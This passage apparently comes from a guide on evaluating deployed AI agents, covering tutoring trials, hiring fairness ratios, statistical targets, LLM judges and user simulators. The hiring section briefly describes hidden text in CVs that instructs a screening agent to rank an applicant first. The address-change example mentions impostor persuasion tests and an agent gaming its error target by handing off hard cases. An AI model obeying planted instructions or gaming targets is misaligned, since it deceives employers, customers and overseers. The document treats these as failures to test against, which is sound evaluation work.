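The working method in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) is easier to recommend. It lists six criteria: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability, and reputational safety. Each change had to improve at least one without compromising the others. The software prioritises authoritative, up-to-date pages, and separate guardrails check the question and the answer. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the user gets a partial answer.

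The main gap is access to an official. Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their records, but the chatbot couldn't connect them to one. At launch, Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) still described better support for contacting departments as future work. This hurts people with unusual cases most, because published guidance is least likely to cover them.

### Old pages and other languages

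A grounding check can't detect that a source page is outdated, so the graders need to include people who know the current rules. The Government of Canada (2025) tested AI Answers, a similar assistant, on 7,851 questions in three trials. Evaluators scored about 30% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 94% to 96.7%. While scoring, the employment department's staff found that one of their own pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms.

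A page can also be up to date and still be wrong. This matters for America.gov, which the White House launched in September 2026 with a promise to answer only from official sources. Gounder notes in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Outside experts therefore need to check a sample of answers against the evidence.

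Canada's English and French scores stayed within about a point of each other. In the first trial, accuracy was lower in the 19 other languages people used, and the team then improved translation and search. In the second trial, 94 answers in 22 other languages scored about as well as those in English and French. That is encouraging, but about four answers per language are too few to rule out a serious problem in one of them.

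Test questions should also specify a place and a date, and some should depend on a recent change. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading general chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some presented outdated facts as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute (ODI) found that accuracy on government questions fell when researchers made models answer more concisely, so agents should be retested when a new length limit is set.

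For a public service, then, the main metrics are legal correctness by topic, language and place, with wrong and incomplete answers counted separately, and the share of people the agent can't help who reach an official. The software should exclude expired pages, link each answer to the dated rule behind it, and offer contact with an official without waiting for the model to suggest it. It would be reasonable to set hard gates at zero test cases in which the agent:

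- tells someone that a clearly illegal act is legal, or that they lack a right they clearly have
- shows one person's records to another
- refuses or stops a benefit without an official's decision
- leaves someone who asks for an official with no way to reach one

### When correct answers are the wrong target

Giving the right answer is the main goal for a public service agent, but a tutor that does so every time may teach very little. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. Everyone then took an exam without help. The table gives the results relative to the students without AI, as reported in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT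 as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

| Practised with | Practice problems solved | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% more | About the same |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have bought either product. The exam showed that the first did harm, while the second, the hint-giving tutor, largely avoided it. However, the tutor's much higher practice scores did not translate into measurable learning.

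An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay, and let about half of them use AI. On later tests without AI, that half scored 0.28 standard deviations (SD) higher than the rest the same day and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the second estimate is less certain. A gain of about a quarter of an SD moves an average student to about the 60th percentile.

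How the students used AI seems to have mattered. Those who had it do the work for them wrote essays that graders rated 1.5 SD above those of students without AI, but the whole advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote unaided. This fits the Turkish result, but the comparison is suggestive at best because the group was only a handful of students (9% of the AI users) and they chose to work that way.

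### Learning gain and answer-giving

Learning gain is a student's score on a test after tutoring minus their score on a comparable test before it, both taken without AI. Some of the gain comes from taking a similar test twice, so evaluators also need a comparison group that had no tutoring. If tutored students go from 12 to 17 correct answers out of 27 and untutored students go from 12 to 15, the tutor accounts for two of the five additional correct answers.

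*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 2,383 students and new questions written to match the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. It also randomized the order of the two test forms, so that an easier second test wouldn't be mistaken for learning. An hour with an AI tutor raised scores by about six percentage points more than an hour of unrelated videos. Averaged over 13 AI tutors, the gain was statistically equivalent to that from human tutors, although the data didn't establish equivalence for the verbal section alone. Students took the second test straight after the lesson, so the study doesn't measure how much they remembered later.

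A school can't run a trial for every new version of an AI tutor, but it can more quickly check the answer-giving rate, which is the share of the tutor's replies that hand over a solution. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 classes used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in about half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Gemini gave direct solutions in 2.1% of its messages and asked guiding questions in 76.4%. The classes that used it scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the other classes on a test that an outside firm wrote and ran.

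The average conversation had about 15 messages, roughly half of them from Gemini, so even at this low rate, about 15% of conversations would contain at least one solution if the solutions were spread at random. A school should therefore count the conversations that contain solutions as well as the messages. A low rate also doesn't show that the hints are correct or that students who are stuck make progress. And because teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, the gain reflects their work as well as the software.

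The average also hides the fact that students who started out stronger gained more, by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting ability. On that estimate, a student one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, while a student one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD. Ghahramani (2026), writing for Google in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, acknowledges this problem.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest trial so far, covering 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would get them a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 SD, with no detectable change in engagement or course ratings. A university that judged the tools by student satisfaction would have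 missed this gain. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

The main target for a tutoring agent should be how much students improve on a delayed test taken without AI, with separate results for those who start out behind. Between trials, evaluators can check how often the agent gives away answers and how accurate its hints are. Before students use the agent alone, teachers can review its draft messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which human tutors approved 76.4% of the AI's messages with no more than two characters changed.

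The software can hold back a worked solution until the student has attempted the problem, and report any sign of abuse or self-harm to a responsible adult. Suitable hard gates reject the agent if, in any test case, it completes graded work, sends sexual content to a child, or fails or excludes a student without a teacher's decision. Giving an answer during practice shouldn't trigger a hard gate, because a worked example is sometimes the best help.

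### The impact ratio in hiring

An employer that uses an agent to screen applicants needs to know whether it passes some groups less often than others. The usual measure, which MIND Interview chose in the Singapore pilot, is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If the agent selects 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67. That is below 0.8, the customary warning level from US federal guidelines of 1978. New York City requires employers that use automated screening tools to publish such ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two.

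A low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination. If an agent selects 9 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the ratio is also 0.67, but chance alone could easily produce that gap, so employers should always report the counts. A ratio above 0.8 can mislead too. If an agent screens CVs, scores a written task and scores an interview, and women's ratio is 0.9 at each stage, every stage passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.73 (0.9³).

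### Changing only the name

A counterfactual test gives an agent two copies of the same application with one detail changed. A lender might run it on loan applications. In hiring, the two copies of a CV might differ only in a name that suggests a different sex or ethnicity. Suppose an employer tests 400 CVs this way. In 22 pairs only the copy with a typically white name passes, and in 8 only the copy with a typically Black name does. If the names made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

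The employer should use many names for each group, because a single name can also suggest age or class. It should also submit identical applications to measure how often the decision changes by chance. As with loans, it needs results for real applicants, measured here by the impact ratio, to catch discrimination based on details such as a career break or attendance at a women's college.

In a large audit of this kind, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang et al., 2025), five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. A comparison by race alone would have mixed the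 penalty for Black men with the advantage for Black women, which is a good reason to use ratios that combine race and gender.

A three-point gap in selection rates may or may not fall below the 0.8 level, depending on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 45% and 42% give a ratio of 0.93, which is above it, while rates of 5% and 2% give 0.4, which is well below. The models date from 2024, and later ones may err in other directions, so an employer has to test its own agent with its own job descriptions.

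### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and more of group A happen to be qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 35 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| All applicants selected | 45 | 30 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 78% | 47% |

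The agent is fair by one standard, because qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected whichever group they are in, and the same is true of unqualified applicants. But group B's impact ratio is 0.67, and a manager who interviews the selected candidates will find that most from group B are unqualified. The employer could bring the ratio to 1 by selecting 45 people from group B, but at least 25 of them would be unqualified. As long as the groups differ in this way and the agent makes such mistakes, no setting satisfies all three standards.

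The table also depends on knowing who is qualified. If the label comes from the ratings of managers who undervalued group B, the real number may be well above 20. Like the lender, the employer gets no results for the people it rejected, so it should have human reviewers assess a random sample of them without seeing the agent's decision.

For a first screening, the most useful fairness metric is probably the share of qualified applicants in each group that the agent rejects, since a wrongly rejected person isn't considered again. The employer should report it with the counterfactual results and the impact ratios for each stage and for the whole process. If an impact ratio is below 0.8, the employer should not release the agent until it can explain how the needs of the job account for the gap and has looked for a less unequal way to meet those needs.

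Guardrails can remove names, photos and dates of birth before scoring. They can also strip hidden text from CVs, because an applicant can use it to instruct the agent to rank them first. A person should confirm rejections, and applicants need a way to ask for a review or a disability adjustment. The agent fails the hard gates if, in any test case, it gives a protected characteristic as a reason for its score, obeys an instruction hidden in a CV, or sends a final rejection that no person has approved.

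## How high should a target be, and how much testing shows that it is met?

An employer that uses an agent to screen applicants already has a target, an impact ratio of 0.8. Most deployers have to choose their own targets and then work out how many test cases would show that the agent meets them. A shop can check a 95% target with a few hundred cases, but it couldn't afford enough cases to confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

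### Where a target comes from

A legal requirement is the easiest target to defend, because the deployer didn't pick it. IMDA gives the example of a regulation that requires 95% accuracy from fraud detection systems. Such requirements are rare, though, and they can be poor targets. A program that flags nothing would reach 95% accuracy as long as no more than 5% of payments are fraudulent.

When an agent takes over work from people, IMDA considers it reasonable to expect at least their level of performance. Customers and regulators understand this standard. The usual objection is that employees' performance hasn't been measured. Many organisations know how many refunds their staff handle but not how many they get wrong, so the target ends up based on a manager's impression. The real level can be low, as with the nurses who matched physicians' triage decisions for 53% of children. A deployer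 can measure both by mixing a few hundred of the employees' past cases with the agent's and having reviewers grade them all without knowing who handled which. Even then, equal error rates don't mean equal harm, because twenty employees make different mistakes, while an agent that misreads one kind of request may misread it every time.

The previous version's score is an easy target to set, because the deployer already has the test. IMDA suggests that a new version should be at least as safe as the old one, and an application at least as safe as the model underneath it. But the old version may never have been good enough, and small declines add up. If each of five updates lowers the success rate by one point and the test can't detect a one-point change, the agent ends up five points worse without ever failing the test. Comparing each new version with the best earlier version, as well as the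 previous one, would reveal the decline.

A target can also come from the loss that the deployer is willing to bear. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the volume of use to get the expected number of failures. A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month and can absorb 50 wrong ones needs a failure rate of at most 0.5%. Unlike the other sources of targets, this method accounts for volume, and it follows the same logic as the cost rule for escalation. The result depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation under three definitions, the narrowest of which counts only harmful answers. An expected loss also doesn't show who bears it, since fifty wrong refunds of $50 cost the same in total as one $2,500 theft from a single customer.

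A hard gate is a better choice for harm that money can't repair. IMDA reserves hard gates for severe or irreversible harm, and its examples include illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm. The threshold is zero failures, so developers fix every failure and test again until none is left. According to IMDA, a pass means that the developer has dealt with the known cases, but the application may still fail on unusual ones. Liang also requires zero critical safety failures before release, and warns that a test with no failures doesn't prove that the probability of failure is zero.

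A hard gate should therefore state how many and what kind of cases the agent must pass, because zero failures in 20 cases is a much weaker requirement than zero in 2,000. The final run also needs fresh cases, because if developers adjust an agent until it passes five cases it used to fail, the pass shows only that it can handle those five.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum accuracy for high-risk AI systems. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires them to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it. Under *Recital 74* (European Commission), the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider that declares 88% accuracy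 could therefore still be in breach if comparable systems routinely reach 97%.

These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. An agent whose model changes every few months may soon lose that exemption. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

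Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. Until the others appear, providers have to justify the accuracy levels they choose.

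### Fixing the target before the test

IMDA advises organisations to set the target before testing. This makes them think about which failures they can accept, and it stops them from getting a score such as 91% and then setting the target to match it.

IMDA accepts a later change to the target if the evidence justifies it. An organisation may tighten the target if the harm turns out to be worse than expected, or lower it if another safeguard now catches the errors. Suppose the shop requires correct amounts in 99% of refunds and the agent reaches 97%. If the shop then adds code that compares each amount with the order price, it can defend a lower target for the agent alone, as long as the agent and code together reach 99%. A launch date isn't a good reason to change the target. Liang wants a record of any waiver and a written justification for every change, since changing a gate can matter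 as much as changing the model.

If there is nothing to compare the agent with, IMDA allows a target based on a quick trial with part of the test data. This is the weakest basis, because it ties the target to what the agent already does.

*READY or Not* (2026) applies the same discipline to the score above which an agent may act without review. On CliniCARE-Bench, the researchers chose this cut-off using development cases, with a safety margin of five percentage points, and froze it before testing on 375 other cases. They computed a lower bound on the success rate for the cases that the agent handled without review. If an agent handles 200 of the 375 this way, the bound is based on only those 200. The estimate for the whole service also depends on an assumed success rate for the human reviewers.

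### How 80 unsafe answers can pass

Singapore's Government Technology Agency built a testing service called Litmus for other government agencies. It sends an application 1,600 prompts on topics such as security, specialised advice and political content, and by default requires 95% of the responses to be safe. IMDA calls this a realistic balance, because most users are harmless and perhaps no application can resist every ingenious attack.

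An application that gives 80 unsafe answers still passes. If 400 of the prompts asked for specialised advice, all 80 unsafe answers could be in that group, which would make one in five of its answers unsafe. So a single failure on a high-stakes topic, such as harmful specialised advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, calls for investigation and a fix whatever the overall score. Agencies can also adjust the 95% threshold, and an agency that gives advice on benefits or medicines would benefit from setting a separate target for each topic.

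### Margins of error

A test score is an estimate, because a different set of cases would have given a slightly different score. For a success rate p on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At a 95% success rate, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 100 test cases and about 1 point with 1,600. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

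An agent that passes 95 of 100 cases has not shown that it meets a 95% target, since its true success rate could easily be 92%. The deployer has to state before testing whether the score itself must reach the target or whether the test must rule out a lower true rate. The second rule is harder to meet with a small test. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 95%, an agent can fail at most 1 of 100 cases, but it can fail 65 (about 4%) of 1,600.

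Comparing two versions of an agent takes fewer test cases if both run on the same ones. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 935. The margins of error overlap, so the scores alone are weak evidence of a difference. But if 30 cases were passed only by the old version and 15 only by the new one, a split this uneven would occur less than 4% of the time if the versions were equally good, so the new version is probably worse.

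### What a clean test proves

The margin formula fails when an agent makes no mistakes, because it gives a margin of zero. Testers instead look for the highest failure rate, ε, that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate that the test can't rule out |
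|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total. Testers should set the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because a tester who continues until the result looks good will pass too many bad agents.

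*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a test that finds no harmful answers supports one failure rate over a rate twice as high. With 520 prompts, this result is about 14 times as likely if the model's failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it provides almost no evidence about which of these lower rates is correct.

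### Why repeated runs count for less

These formulas assume independent trials, and repeated runs of one case provide no independent evidence about other cases. Suppose the shop writes 30 refund cases, runs each 100 times and sees no failure in 3,000 runs. If the agent always fails on 5% of customer requests, there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that 30 randomly chosen cases include none of those requests. The shop would then report a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 5%.

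Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M cases with N runs each:

variance of the score = (variance between cases + run-to-run variance ÷ N) ÷ M

Running each case more times reduces only the part of the margin of error that comes from run-to-run variation. Agents A and B, which both succeed in 90% of attempts, are the two extremes. Agent A fails at random, while agent B always succeeds or always fails on a given case. With 100 cases and one run of each case, both scores have a margin of error of about 6 points. With 100 runs of each case, agent A's margin falls to 0.6 points, but agent B's stays at about 6 because the extra runs add no information. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation to show where an agent lies between these extremes. The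 intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between cases, so it is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B.

Reworded cases raise the same problem. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, expanded 60 original requests into 600 and ran each one ten times. The researchers adjusted their confidence intervals because versions of the same request tend to get similar results. If all the versions of a request succeeded or failed together, 6,000 runs without a failure would count as only 60 trials, and the true failure rate could still be almost 5%.

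If a deployer has a budget for 3,000 runs, testing 3,000 different cases shows more about how the agent will handle customers' untested requests than running 30 cases 100 times each. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency, as pass^k does.

### Failure rates in aviation and industry

Some industries demand failure rates far below anything in the table. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The strictest level for industrial safety systems, SIL 4, allows between one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. (Rabanser and colleagues give only the stricter end.)

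By the rule of three, showing that an agent meets the industrial level would take 30,000 to 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The aviation target would take three billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years. A company would struggle to write 300,000 different cases with correct answers, and it would have to start again whenever the model changed. Even a very large test may produce no failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some combinations of model and task type produced none within a budget of 100,000 evaluations, so the researchers couldn't reliably estimate their failure rates.

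Aircraft makers calculate the overall failure rate from the failure rates of individual parts, the backups for each part and the ways a fault can spread, rather than flying three billion test hours. This works because the parts behave predictably and mostly fail independently. If two independent checks each miss one error in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000.

Agents don't fit that calculation well. US regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically, while an agent's output varies. A second agent may also be a poor backup. In their paper on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model often fail together, and warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. Two agents built on the same model might both miss nearly one error in 100.

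Kaur derives a similar limit statistically. Suppose testers can run at most 100,000 prompts. For any rate of harm below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test that finds no harm less than doubles the odds that the true rate is half that rate rather than the full rate. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### What else can carry the argument

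The most useful other evidence is a limit on what the agent can do, such as the refund tool's $100 ceiling, because engineers can check the limit in the code instead of estimating a rare failure rate. Pan and colleagues also recommend fixed stopping conditions and transactions that staff can reverse. These limits don't make the agent more accurate, but they leave fewer kinds of failure that the deployer must keep extremely rare.

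Tests that provoke failures are also more efficient than ordinary ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack works against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. However, testers seldom know those two percentages for a real attack.

Staged release produces evidence from real cases while people can still catch mistakes. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a scheme in which an agent may act alone after enough clean runs with human approval, and the count returns to zero whenever the reviewer rejects something. After ten approvals in a row, the failure rate could still be 26%. According to the paper, the clean runs may also reflect the reviewer's skill, because a person has passed every run that counts. A deployer can avoid this problem by fixing the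 number of proposals in advance and counting each one the reviewer corrects as an agent failure.

Small failure rates also add up over many actions, as they do over the citations in a brief. In the paper's example, it takes about 600 runs without a failure to establish that the failure rate is at most 0.5%, and that rate still allows an average of five mistakes in 1,000 unsupervised actions.

To combine these pieces of evidence, Pan and colleagues propose a reliability case, a written argument that must state what counts as a failure, the conditions under which the claim holds, and the evidence for it. The conditions cover the intended users, the kinds of input and the tools. The evidence stops being valid when the model, the documents or the tools change. The deployer usually writes the case and wants to release the agent, so a tidy argument may hide a weak step. It helps to have someone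 outside the team try to refute the case, and to write down in advance what would overturn each claim. Liang's release report should also list known blind spots.

### An agent that changes customers' addresses

Suppose the shop wants an agent to handle about 20,000 delivery address changes a month. The shop counts a change as wrong if the stored address isn't the one the customer asked for, or if the agent says it made a change when it didn't. Changing another customer's account, or making a change for an impostor, is a separate and much more serious failure.

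**Choosing the target.** No law sets a maximum error rate for the shop, and there is no earlier version of the agent to compare with. The shop therefore audits 1,000 changes made by employees and finds 12 wrong, or 1.2%, with a margin of about 0.6% to 2.1%. The shop handles 20,000 changes a month and a lost parcel costs $25 on average, so the employees' errors cost about $6,000 a month. The shop is willing to lose $5,000 a month, which allows 200 errors, so it records a target error rate below 1%. It also limits hand-overs to 10% of requests, because an agent could meet the error target by handing over every difficult address.

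The shop wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%. Tests with different numbers of cases could establish this, but a good agent is likely to fail a test with few cases.

| Different test cases | Most errors allowed | Chance that an agent with a true error rate of 0.4% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 94% |

The shop picks 2,000 past requests at random, each from a different customer. Employees check the correct address for each request before the test, and the agent then handles each request once. The shop also tests a smaller set of rare cases, such as foreign postcodes and temporary addresses, and reports those results separately so that they don't distort the estimate.

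The hard gate is that no test case may end with a change to the wrong account or a change without an identity check. The shop would tolerate at most one such change in 100,000 conversations, or about two a year. Showing this by testing alone would take 300,000 conversations without a failure, which is 15 months of real traffic. So the shop builds the address tool to take the account number from the customer's login instead of from the model. It also sends a notice to the customer's existing email address after every change and holds expensive orders to a new address for 48 hours. Engineers call the tool directly with other customers' account numbers, and testers run 300 different conversations in which an impostor tries to persuade the agent. If no attempt succeeds, the shop can rule out a success rate above 1% for attempts like these, but it has to rely on the tool's design for the rest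 of the claim.

The agent is released in two stages. Employees first check 1,000 live changes before they take effect, and the agent passes if it gets at most four wrong. It then acts alone, and employees check a random sample of 500 changes each month. The agent is stopped if a month's sample contains more than ten errors. If the true error rate is 1%, this happens by chance in about 1% of months. If the rate rises to 3%, the check has about an 88% chance of stopping the agent in the first month.

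**Writing the case.** The shop's argument fits in a short table:

| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the question |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of changes are wrong | At most 12 errors in 2,000 past requests and 4 in 1,000 live ones | A new model, prompt or delivery country; more than ten errors in a monthly sample |
| The agent can't change another customer's account | The tool takes the account from the login; it rejected every direct call | Any change to the tool or the login; a single wrong account |
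| Staff can undo a wrong change before an expensive order ships | The 48-hour hold; a drill in which staff restored 50 old addresses | A shorter hold; a failed drill |

The table doesn't show whether the login itself is secure. An impostor with a customer's stolen password can still change that customer's address, however accurate the agent is. The shop has to measure that risk separately. Until it does, the notice to the existing email address and the 48-hour hold are the main protection.

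## Do test scores and automated graders predict how an agent does in use?

The shop's address-change agent had to pass a test on 2,000 past requests and then another on 1,000 live ones. The live test is needed because results on past requests don't reliably predict results in use. The grader may misjudge the agent's work, or the test may differ from what customers ask.

### How organisations check the agents they run

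*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan and colleagues, gives the most detailed picture of current practice. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Among those who answered the question on evaluation, 74% had people check the agent's outputs, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied instead on users' feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of the agent.

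Only 31 people answered the question on evaluation, so the 74% represents 23 people and has a margin of error of about 15 points. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They also didn't compare the error rates of agents evaluated in different ways. The study therefore shows that human checking is common, but not that it is sufficient, so a hospital can't justify having no test set on the grounds that most other teams have none.

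Many developers don't seem to trust their own evaluation methods. For *AlphaEval* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, out of 50 they had invited. Of the 27, 63% had low confidence that a model update or prompt change had made their product better. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and at 19, developers did the testing as a side task. All the companies had links to one start-up accelerator, so the figures are weak evidence about banks or hospitals.

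### Checking an LLM judge against experts

To check a judge, a company can take a random sample of the agent's replies and have two experts grade each one without seeing the judge's verdict. The experts then settle their disagreements, and the company compares their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose it does this for 100 of the refund agent's replies:

| | Experts pass the reply | Experts fail the reply |
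|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 88 | 7 |
| Judge fails it | 2 | 3 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 91 of the 100 replies but misses seven of the ten bad ones. A judge that passed every reply would agree on 90. When most replies are acceptable, raw agreement is high almost regardless of how well the judge spots bad ones.

Cohen's kappa, the measure from the Dialpad study, corrects for chance agreement:

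kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here the experts pass 90% of replies and the judge passes 95%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 85.5% of replies (0.90 × 0.95) and both would fail 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05), so chance agreement is 86%. Actual agreement is 91%, which gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36, compared with 0 for a judge that passes every reply.

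Kappa treats missing a bad reply and wrongly failing a good one as equally serious, and its value depends on the share of replies that are bad. A judge that catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly fails 10% of good ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the replies are bad, but only 0.59 if a tenth are. The company should also report the judge's miss rate and false alarm rate. With only ten bad replies in the sample, the true miss rate could be from about 35% to 93%, so the experts need to grade more bad replies before anyone relies on it.

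Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In the study by Pan and colleagues, human labellers reached a kappa of only 0.636 even on a fairly simple task, sorting survey answers by industry. A company should calculate the kappa between its two experts before they discuss their disagreements, and compare the judge's kappa with that.

### Judges of contracts and clinical notes

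*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of using LLM judges, mostly to review contracts and compliance documents. In one test, an agent flagged a 36-month contract term with automatic renewal that broke the client's rules. The judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon. In another, the agent correctly identified a clause that didn't belong in the contract, but the judge failed it because its explanation lacked a particular phrase.

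Wahi could measure agreement between scores only on a separate set of 54 software projects, whose code quality the judge rated from 1 to 5. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions left exact agreement with the reference scores at 43% to 46%, no better than at the start. Asking the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 43% to 52%, with the criteria unchanged.

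That gain amounts to five projects out of 54. A model calibrated against senior engineers also set 39 of the reference scores, so for most projects the experiment compared one model with another. Asking for reasons first takes little effort and is worth trying, but a company shouldn't count on a similar gain. A judge tuned on 15 of the projects reached 80% agreement on those 15 but only 52% on all 54, so a company should tune its judge on one set of expert-graded cases and measure it on another.

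Experts' time is expensive, so Dejl and Pearson (2026), in *EvalSense*, tried a cheaper check. They used models to write clinical notes from 120 conversations between doctors and patients. A model then reworded the notes without changing their meaning, made small changes to their content, or changed them substantially. A good grader's scores should fall as the content changes more. The researchers tested 13 graders, including these:

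| Grader | Average correlation with the expected order |
|---|---|
| LLM judge using Gemma 3 27B | 0.998–0.999 |
| LLM judge using Qwen3 14B | 0.924–0.967 |
| BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the text | 0.431 |
| ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words | 0.049 |

The check can rule out a poor grader, such as one that lowers a score mainly because the wording has changed. It is less useful for choosing between good graders. The Gemma and Qwen judges both did well on the check, but the Gemma judge gave its highest scores to notes by Gemma models and the Qwen judge to notes by a Qwen model. Dejl and Pearson didn't compare the scores with clinicians' ratings, so it is unclear which judge was right. Substantial changes are also easier to notice than one missing allergy, so a hospital could make the check harder by deleting single facts that matter for treatment.

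### When a rule-based check is better

A rule-based check is better than an LLM judge when the correct result can be specified exactly in code, such as the amount of a refund, its recipient, or whether the identity check came first. It gives the same result every time, and a confident explanation from the agent can't change it. In Wahi, a failed rule always overrides the judge's approval.

That arrangement works only if the rules are sound. One of Wahi's rules required at least 50% overlap between the words in a quoted clause and those in a reference passage. It rejected correct quotations that had replaced standard wording with an ellipsis. When a correct answer can take many forms, a judge that the company has checked against experts is usually better than a rule.

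### Why results change after release

The simulated customers in many agent tests are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

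The choice of simulator can affect an agent's measured success rate as much as a new version of the agent. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's success rate changed by nearly nine percentage points when only the model playing the customer was switched, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. A simulator can also favour one agent over another. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately introduced a bias of this kind that changed the agents' ranking, and four existing sets of checks all missed it. A shop choosing between two agents should use several simulators and have some real people attempt the same tasks.

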